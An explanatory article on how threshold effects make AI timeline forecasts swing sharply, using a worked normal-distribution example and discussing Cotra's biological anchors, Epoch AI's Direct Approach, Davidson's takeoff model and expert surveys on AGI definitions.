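# Threshold effects in AI forecasts: how a few variables can move a probability from near zero to near one

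## How a small change in an assumption can become a large change in a probability

A threshold effect in a forecast is an abrupt change in the predicted outcome when an input passes a particular value. Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are prone to such effects because they usually concern whether an event, such as the full automation of AI research, will happen by some date. A forecaster may make dozens of assumptions, but one or two of them often determine whether the event happens by that date. Two people who agree about everything else can then put the probability of the same event at 2% and at 98%.

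Many of these forecasts come from a model, a set of equations that turns assumptions about the present and about rates of change into a prediction. The numbers that a forecaster feeds into the equations are called parameters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will take over the work of an AI company's programmers and researchers, has 33 parameters and rests partly on data and partly on what its makers call intuitive guesses. One parameter governs whether successive doublings in the length of task that AI can complete become easier or harder. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that parameter alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

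Thomas Kwa wrote that note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and it presents a smaller model with eight parameters. He gave several of the underlying quantities an uncertainty range instead of a single value. For example, he used a range of 25% to 50% for the share of AI research and development tasks that AI had automated by January 2026. Within each range he used a triangular distribution, which peaks at one value and falls in a straight line to zero at either end.

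A Monte Carlo simulation can then draw a random value from each range, run the model, record the date on which the event occurs, and repeat with new values. Each run produces one history, and Kwa plotted 40 of them. The probability of the event by a given year is the share of runs in which it has happened by then. *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008) describes the same procedure for laboratory measurement, where an error in each instrument reading affects the final result.

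The median date is the date by which half the runs have reached the event. In Kwa's model, the median for the automation of 99% of AI research and development is 2032. This means the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, though the median is easy to misread as the date on which a forecaster expects the event to happen. Forecasters also revise their medians as evidence arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the model, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The project uses that term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools.

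### A worked example

Suppose an event will happen once some input, such as computing power, has grown by D orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the input grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold, it grows by 2.5 orders in five years. The event then happens within five years if D is 2.5 or less.

For a forecaster who knows D exactly there is nothing more to say. At D = 2.4 the event is certain to arrive in time, and at D = 2.6 it is certain not to. Now let the forecaster know D only roughly, and describe that knowledge with a bell curve (a normal distribution) that has mean m and standard deviation s. The probability of the event within five years is the part of the curve that lies at or below 2.5:

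P = Φ((2.5 − m) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. With m = 3 and s = 0.25, the threshold of 2.5 is two standard deviations below the mean, so P is about 2%. In a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws of D, about 230 would fall below 2.5. If the mean is 2 instead, the threshold is two standard deviations above it, about 9,770 draws would fall below 2.5, and P is about 98%.

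The size of that jump depends on s.

| Standard deviation of D | Five-year probability, mean D = 3 | Five-year probability, mean D = 2 | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | moves from year 6 to year 4 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | moves from year 6 to year 4 |
| 3 | 43% | 57% | moves from year 6 to year 4 |

Every row makes the same change of assumption, a tenfold cut in the requirement, which amounts to only two years of growth. With s = 0.25, this cut moves the probability from near zero to near one. With s = 3, it raises the probability by 13 percentage points. The median date shifts by two years in all three cases. The same disagreement can therefore look large when forecasters report the chance of an event within five years and small when they report median dates.

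Close to the threshold, much smaller changes can matter when s is small. Cutting the mean from 2.55 to 2.45 lowers the requirement by about a fifth. With s = 0.25, that raises the probability from 42% to 58%, but with s = 3 it adds only slightly more than one percentage point.

The probability jumps this sharply only if the other inputs are also nearly certain. The example has so far assumed a growth rate of exactly half an order of magnitude a year. If that rate instead has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders a year, growth over five years is 2.5 orders with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the standard deviation of D is only 0.25, moving its mean from 3 to 2 now raises the probability from about 19% to 81%, which is still a large change, but neither figure is close to zero or one.

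Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a forecast with this structure in 2020. She based it on a probability distribution for the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI, one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, using the methods of the time. Her distribution put about half its weight below 10^35 operations, which is some twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more than was used to train the largest systems of the time. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, argued that far more of the weight belonged below that mark, and calculated that someone who put 80% there should have a median date of around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. He thought that most other quibbles with her report made little difference to the answer. His own figure for this one variable was 90%, which he reached largely by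 imagining what engineers could build with that much more computing power.

### Why uncertainty smooths a threshold

For any single value of D, the answer in the worked example is yes or no, so a graph of the answer against the requirement is a step. The probability is an average of many such steps, one for each value of D the forecaster considers possible. If those values lie close together, nearly all of them cross the threshold when their mean shifts, and the probability changes sharply. If they lie far apart, a shift of one order of magnitude moves only a few of them across.

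Which case applies depends on how precisely the evidence establishes the computing requirement. A standard deviation of 0.25 means knowing the requirement to within a factor of about 1.8, and a standard deviation of 3 means a factor of a thousand. The second is nearer the truth for forecasts that use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. They also call the sensitivity of these forecasts to their parameters "extreme", since modest changes in the biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades. A wide distribution makes the probability for any one year less sensitive to such changes, but the predicted date remains uncertain.

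A wider distribution is not automatically more cautious. At a mean of 3, widening s from 0.25 to 3 raises the five-year probability from 2% to 43%, without any new evidence that the event is easier to achieve. The wider distribution also puts about 16% of its weight on values of D below zero, which would mean that the world already has more of the input than the event requires. A forecaster who rules that out has to truncate the distribution at zero, which changes the probability again.

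Chance in the process itself also smooths a threshold. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI progress that feeds on itself and runs to infinity at a finite date. When progress is perfectly smooth, that date is 16.65 months away under the illustrative parameters, so the chance of reaching it within a year is zero. When progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times, the single date becomes a range, which is wider if the ideas are fewer and larger. With few, large ideas, 14–20% of the probability falls within the first year. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast, but they show that a probability can change gradually around a threshold even for someone who knows every parameter exactly.

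Then there is the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that a reader should want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction lowers figures close to 100% and hardly changes figures in the middle. In the worked example, a 20% chance that the model is unsound, with even odds on the event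 in that case, changes 2% to 12% and 98% to 88%.

The even odds in that last calculation are a guess. This is the method's weak point, because a model can't be used to estimate how likely an event is if that same model is wrong. Forecasters mostly use their judgement to correct for model error. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran its model with his own parameters and got a median of late 2030. He then moved his personal median to mid 2032, chiefly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out. His 90th percentile moved much further, from 2062 to 2085.

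### Steep responses, changes of regime and dominant variables

People call a forecast "sensitive" to an input in three senses, and one can apply without the others.

In the worked example, the probability rises steeply but continuously as the mean of D falls. Nothing in the world behaves differently on the two sides of 2.5. The input grows by half an order of magnitude a year throughout, and the threshold is at 2.5 only because the forecaster asked about five years. If the forecaster had asked about six, it would be at 3.

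A change of regime is a change in how a system behaves. Climate scientists use a strict version of the idea, the tipping point, which Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) defines as a threshold beyond which change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating. In AI forecasting, the clearest case is AI research done by AI systems. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when such research would keep accelerating without additional hardware or human researchers. One of his two conditions is that a ratio, the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Each round of progress then provides more research effort than the next round needs, and growth speeds up as long as his other condition, on the range of tasks AI can do, also holds. If the ratio is below 1, each round provides less than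 the next one needs, and growth slows. The threshold of 1 follows from the equations and doesn't depend on which deadline a forecaster chooses.

A change of regime can be gradual, however. In Tadepalli's model, the long-run growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r − 1) with each doubling of cumulative research, where r is the lower of his two ratios. The growth rate rises by about 5% per doubling when r = 1.07 and falls by about 5% when r = 0.93. An observer would struggle to tell these cases apart at first, but after ten doublings the growth rate has risen by more than 60% in the first case and fallen by nearly 40% in the second. A small difference in r can therefore greatly change a forecast for the distant future while barely affecting a forecast for next year.

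The remaining sense of the word concerns where a forecast's uncertainty comes from. In *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models*, Hamby (1994) calls a parameter "sensitive" if it significantly influences the result, and "important" if its uncertainty adds substantially to the result's uncertainty. An important parameter is always sensitive, because its uncertainty could not otherwise affect the result, but a sensitive parameter is not important if its value is known precisely. In the worked example, when D has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, increasing the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year raises the five-year probability from 2% to 50%. The growth rate is therefore sensitive, but it is not important if forecasters know it exactly.

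Tadepalli's efficiency ratio is proportional to the measured rate of efficiency progress, and his other ratio is proportional to the rate at which AI systems take on longer tasks. A 10% increase in either rate therefore raises its ratio by 10%. But learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether research keeps accelerating, while learning the other rate would remove almost none. This is because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and his central estimate of the efficiency ratio is 1.07, close to the threshold. The other rate is better measured, and the central estimate of its ratio is 3.45, so plausible errors in that rate alone seldom move the ratio across the threshold.

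### What a middling probability can hide

A probability from a model of this kind is the share of the forecaster's distribution that lies beyond the threshold. Readers cannot infer from the probability how that share is spread, because very different distributions can give the same number.

Suppose two research groups have each studied D closely. One is confident that it is about 2 and the other that it is about 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first would give the event a 98% probability of happening within five years, and the second would give it 2%. A reader who trusts them equally will report 50%. A forecaster who is sure that D is close to 2.5, with the same standard deviation, will also report 50%, but expects the event in about the fifth year, give or take a year. A single good measurement of D could move the reader's forecast close to 0% or 100%. The forecaster has little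 left to learn, and whether the event happens before the deadline may matter less than the fact that it will happen at about that time.

In Tadepalli's headline result, research went on accelerating in 49% of the 200,000 sets of inputs he drew. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% "is not the probability" of the event. It is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and running more draws would make that share more precise without improving the ranges.

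## How the definition of the event decides the forecast

In the worked example, D stood for a fact that forecasters had yet to discover. But D is also partly a choice, because the computing power an event requires depends on what AI must be able to do for the event to count as having happened. A stricter definition can raise D and move a forecast across a threshold, just as a discouraging measurement can.

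In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked the same people for forecasts under several definitions. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The median estimate of the share of paid human tasks that AI could already do was 21.5%. Respondents also estimated how many years would pass before there was a 50% chance that AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of those tasks at least as well as a typical person.

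| Share of paid human tasks that AI must be able to do | Median answer in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 20% | already reached |
| 50% | 10 years |
| 90% | 25 years |
| 99% | 50 years |

Based on these answers, someone in 2018 could have said that the event had already happened if they set the threshold at 20%, or that it was 50 years away if they set it at 99%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the median forecast from 25 years to 50. Requiring one broadly capable system instead of many specialised ones raised the median for 90% from 25 years to 32.5 but left the median for 99% at 50.

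### Tasks, occupations and the wording of a question

A much larger survey found a gap of decades between the forecasts for two events that ought to be nearly the same. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116.

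An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey, so it is unlikely to be a sampling fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. They note that people in the occupations group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

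The form of the answer mattered too. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for probabilities by fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities. In the raw answers, reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent who supplied a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who supplied a probability gave only a 30% chance over the same period. The survey assigned the two forms at random, so the difference comes from the question and not from what the two groups knew.

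Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. Pooling explains only part of the change, because he also took the median across respondents, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged their probabilities. He has very little confidence that his method is better. His more useful finding may be that respondents were polarised about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near one, a split that a single median date does not show.

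These views date from 2023, and the range remains in later surveys. In April and May 2026, a panel of experts answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI with broadly human-level abilities that has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition put to the panel. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The event being forecast was that more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed.

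The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did happen. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the overall chance of the event by then is only 40% (80% × 50%), and it does not reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030, from its 2025 survey, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That seems a harder test than 90% of tasks, yet the date is 20 years earlier. The definitions can't explain this difference, which probably depends more on who answered.

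### Reliability as a hidden cut-off

Forecasts that define an event by the tasks AI can do usually don't specify how often it has to succeed. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If AI completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the project with probability p^50. At p = 98%, that is about 36%. Raising p by 1.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, raises the project's chance of success to about 95%.

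The required success rate also affects the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete. METR gives horizons for 50% and for 80% success. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, the horizons H at two success rates a and b are related by

H(a) / H(b) = ln(a) / ln(b)

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Under the formula, the same model would succeed half the time on tasks of about 9.6 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. Real failures are not spread as evenly as the formula assumes, because an AI can notice and repair some mistakes and cannot do some tasks at all. The formula therefore shows how large the effect can be, but it does not replace a measurement at 99%.

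The required reliability changes a forecast more when progress is slower. By the formula, a 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as a 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who requires 99% will put a milestone two years later than one who accepts 50%. If they double every two years, the difference is 12 years.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across the family and across repeated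 tries.

A model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right 89% of the time, so multiplication alone would produce much of the fall. Weaker models fell much further. Among 12 models from three companies, scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100% when one success was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when consistency was required. A forecaster could call these systems nearly identical or very different, depending on the counting rule. The scope of the definition also matters, because 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which a definition limited to written work would leave out.

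### Claims that general intelligence has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (*Noema*, 2023) that the leading language models of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They emphasized generality, meaning competence across many topics, tasks and languages and the ability to take on new tasks from instructions. They accepted that the models made many mistakes. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), arguing that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field.

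People who reject the claim often apply a different test. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sarma and colleagues, compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4, a leading model when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote, scores 27% on their scale, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57%. Both have serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The two sides could agree on what GPT-4 can and cannot do and still disagree on whether it is an AGI, because one side judges it by the breadth of its abilities and the other also considers its weaknesses.

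Under some other definitions, even complete knowledge of a system's abilities would not settle whether it qualifies. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues point out that this does not specify which tasks count or what "most" means. Definitions of transformative AI depend on a system's effects, so a system could be powerful enough to transform society but not yet count because it is not widely used.

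Nobody can mark a forecast right or wrong if it also fails to define the event. The last of the nine predictions for the following 12 months in investor Nathan Benaich's 2026 *State of AI Report* is "AGI 2027". It comes without a definition, as Lee (2026) observes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction. The prediction came true years ago by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using a much stricter test, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

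### How quickly a cut-off can pass

A demanding cut-off can seem far off even if AI will reach it soon. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If a forecaster had defined the automation of remote work as success on 10%, 25% or 40% of these projects, the event would have happened within 13 months. Anthropic reported about 21% for two other recent models, so whether AI had passed the 40% cut-off depended on a single model.

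If the odds of an acceptable result (successes divided by failures) kept growing at the average pace of those 13 months, the score would rise from 50% to 90% in about nine months and to 99% in about nine more. But two measurements cannot establish a trend, and the projects that AI still fails may take longer because they may be hard for reasons that have not yet mattered.

Forecasters have misjudged other cut-offs in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the score is for one quarter's questions, which change over time. In the later survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time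 horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos came within 20 minutes of that before the survey finished.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts. He found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Because these forecasts were about measurable cut-offs, the results don't show that forecast dates for AGI are too late by the same margin. An AI system can reach the cut-off on a benchmark without having the wider abilities that people took the benchmark to represent.

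### When a definition changes a decision

The definition of an event doesn't change the effects AI will have, but a person who has to prepare for the event needs to know which event a date refers to. The definition changes their decision if it means they have to act now instead of later.

In 2026, a ministry might want to reform its schools before machines can do all human work. If the reform takes 20 years, the ministry would have to start within one year to finish by the researchers' median for tasks, 2047, but could wait 70 years if it used their median for occupations, 2116. If the reform took only five years, the ministry could wait for now under either definition.

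A more cautious ministry might want to be ready by the time the chance reaches 10%. The same researchers put that point at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The difference is now 10 years instead of 69, and a 20-year reform would be too late under either definition, so the choice between them no longer affects whether to start.

Different decisions also depend on forecasts of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system with some ability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Electricity took decades to raise productivity across manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past technologies are not a reliable guide to how long the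 effects of AI will take. Labour policy can wait for more economic evidence, but safety measures have to be timed to the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which may come before AGI however it is defined. Several AI companies have therefore tied their safety rules to particular abilities, for example in cybersecurity or biology, and the dispute over what counts as AGI makes little difference to those rules.

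Agreeing on a definition removes only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. People can expect similar benchmark scores and still differ by decades over when AI will match humans, because they disagree about how much ability outside the test a given score implies.

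## Forecasts that depend on how much computing power is needed

In the worked example, an event happened once some input had grown by D orders of magnitude. Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI treat computing power as that input. The forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train the AI, projects how many operations developers will be able to afford, and looks for the year when they can afford enough.

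Supply depends on how much a developer will spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much the algorithms achieve with each operation. Forecasters multiply the three to get effective compute, which grows when companies build larger data centres and also when researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. If supply is G orders of magnitude below the requirement and grows by g orders a year, the wait in years is

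T = G / g

Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10^34 operations and a developer will spend $1 billion, which buys 10^26 operations at 10^17 per dollar. The gap is about 8.5 orders of magnitude. It narrows by 0.12 orders a year if spending doubles every 2.5 years, by another 0.12 if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and by 0.15 if better algorithms halve the requirement every two years. Together, these trends narrow the gap by 0.39 orders a year and close it in about 22 years.

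If the computing power required is an order of magnitude higher, the forecast date is 2.6 years later. Doubling the growth rate would make the date 11 years earlier, because the rate applies to the whole increase in computing power needed. Forecasters argued mostly about the requirement, because nobody knew it to within several orders of magnitude, but an error in the growth rate turned out to matter more.

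### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

The numbers in that example are close to those in Cotra's forecast. She announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that its estimates were "very much in flux".

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others forecast AI by asking when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap, and their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that they had underestimated how much computing power it would take to find the right program for such a computer to run. In her report, she treats that search as training and estimates the computing power it requires in six ways, which she calls biological anchors.

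She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. The lifetime anchor starts from the operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor adds up the operations performed by our ancestors' brains since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

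Three more anchors assume a neural network roughly the size of the brain, but differ in how long the AI must work before it gets feedback on its performance. A language model gets feedback after each word, but a program learning to play the video game *StarCraft* may have to finish a ten-minute game first. The longer the wait, the more computation each lesson takes. The genome anchor assumes an AI with only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.

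A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives the median requirement for each anchor and the weight that Cotra put on it.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
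| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% | 100% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution spans about 22. The low end overlapped with the amounts of computation that developers were already using. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Google used more than 10^24 to train PaLM in 2022. Cotra set the median of the lifetime anchor much higher, at 10^28, partly because existing programs learn less efficiently than people and partly because someone would probably have already built anything that needed so little computation. Under assumptions like those in the example, even 10^28 would have come within reach in five or six years.

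The highest estimates of the computing power needed would not be reached this century. Cotra capped future progress at about six orders of magnitude from cheaper hardware and, for the evolution anchor, five from better algorithms. Even with those gains and a training run costing $1 trillion, the available computing power would be about a tenth of the evolution anchor's median.

The combined forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

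The running total of the weights passes 50% at the anchor with feedback within 12 days, so that anchor largely sets the median date. If all six anchors had equal weights of 15%, the total would pass 50% at the same anchor, which explains why Cotra found that equal weights hardly changed her median. But equal weights would triple the weight on the lifetime anchor, and she acknowledged that they gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years. A forecaster who put 60% on the lifetime anchor would have expected transformative AI within about a decade, and one who put 60% on the evolution anchor would not have expected it this century. Cotra called the choice of weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and almost all her critics focused on it.

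Raising the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion also increased the estimated chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved Cotra's median forecast to about 2040. She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI would need to do. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought one that could automate most AI research would be enough. This also made the anchors with quick feedback more plausible, because AI research involves many short tasks that a program can check. She also corrected her estimate of hardware prices, which made computation nearly ten times cheaper from the start. That is equivalent to about two and a half years of change at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year.

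### What to do with weight on "this should already have happened"

A distribution that spans 22 orders of magnitude is likely to put some weight on requirements that developers have already met. In the earlier example where the remaining gap D has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, about 16% of the weight lies below zero. If the event has not happened, the forecaster can remove that weight and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. The chance that D is 2.5 or less then becomes

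(0.434 − 0.159) / (1 − 0.159) = 0.33

The removal cuts the five-year probability from 43% to 33% and moves the median from year 6 to about year 7.

This calculation is right if the event would have followed promptly and visibly once there was enough computing power. It removes too much weight if developers could have had enough computing power and still not produced the event, for example because nobody had tried or because they lacked the right data. If there is a 30% chance of such an obstacle, the weight below zero should fall from 16% to about 5%. Knowing the computing requirement doesn't help predict when the obstacle will go away.

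Cotra thought it very unlikely that a transformative AI could cost $1 million to train without anyone having trained one, so she sharply reduced the probability she gave to costs that low. She made smaller reductions as the cost rose towards $30 billion, where she could not say whether someone would already have trained one. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she was assuming their view was wrong.

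Sometimes forecasters should trust the model itself less. Suppose a model's estimate of the remaining gap has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that 98% of its weight lies below zero. After the forecaster removes that weight, the remaining 2% gives a median wait of about three months. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster repeats the correction, the median wait is again two or three months, so the model will keep predicting an imminent event for as long as it is corrected this way.

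The remedy is to compare this model with others. Under this model, the event had only a 2% chance of not happening. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in this model and in one that put almost no weight below zero should now have about 2% confidence in this one. The same comparison would lower confidence in the model with 16% of its weight below zero only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

Crox (2025), in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, estimated that training the best systems of late 2024 took about 10^27 operations in effective terms, and that this figure was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it passed 10^28, Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, before the end of 2025. AI has not yet changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, so a forecaster should now distrust the anchor. Keeping only the upper tail of its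 distribution would produce another forecast that always places the event in the near future.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a way to estimate how much computing power is needed without using the brain as a reference point. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) explains the method's steps and tests its inputs.

The method, called the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of more than 400 language models. The law relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and the amount of training data. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every next word a person writes. The error above that minimum measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing, and so how much evidence each word gives a judge trying to tell the two apart. Halving this excess error doubles the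 amount of text an ideal judge needs to identify the machine with 90% confidence.

Epoch AI then assumes that an AI is as competent as a human scientist if a judge cannot tell the two apart within the length of a scientific paper. It intends the resulting estimate of the computing power needed as an upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists so closely.

The "human slowdown factor" is how many times more text a real judge needs than an ideal one, and a higher value makes the AI's task easier. No one had measured it, and Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 6.6 at the 10th percentile to 433 at the 90th. With these inputs the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a median date of 2033.

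This forecast is very sensitive to the two judgements about imitation. According to DeepMind's published figures, when model size and data are in the best proportion, the excess error shrinks only inversely with the 0.15 power of computation. An AI that must keep up the imitation ten times as long therefore needs about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of computation. The table applies this rule to the middle of each range that Convergence Analysis tried.

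| Change of input | Approximate extra computation | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5–100 | 2.5 orders | 2039 |
| Imitation must last ten times as long | 6.5 orders | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2–5 | 8 orders | 2076 |

The later orders of magnitude take longer to cover, partly because the model caps spending and efficiency. Convergence Analysis considered none of these inputs wildly implausible.

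Changes in the other direction made much less difference, and the earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. By default, the model removes the weight on requirements up to 10^25 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time, so those requirements cannot bring the date forward. That cut-off is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations in February 2025, and about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027. Raising the cut-off would push the forecast later, unless new evidence also lowered the estimated requirement.

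The scaling law was also uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the law did not fit the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into a version of the forecast with somewhat different assumptions. The median estimate of the computing required fell from 10^36 to 10^34 operations, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of it arriving by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%.

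### Tom Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both treat the arrival of advanced AI as the crossing of a single threshold. Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added a second threshold in 2023. His model estimates when AI will be able to do 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by value, and when it will be able to do all of them.

The most important inputs to Davidson's forecast are the training requirement for full automation, which he took from Cotra's work, and the gap in effective compute between partly capable AI and full automation. According to a 2023 review on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought the gap could be anywhere from one to nine orders of magnitude. Open Philanthropy's summary gives his best guess as four. If effective compute grew by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that gap would take about ten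 years. Davidson's median was only three years, because he expected partly capable AI to attract investment and speed up research. His median date for full automation was 2043.

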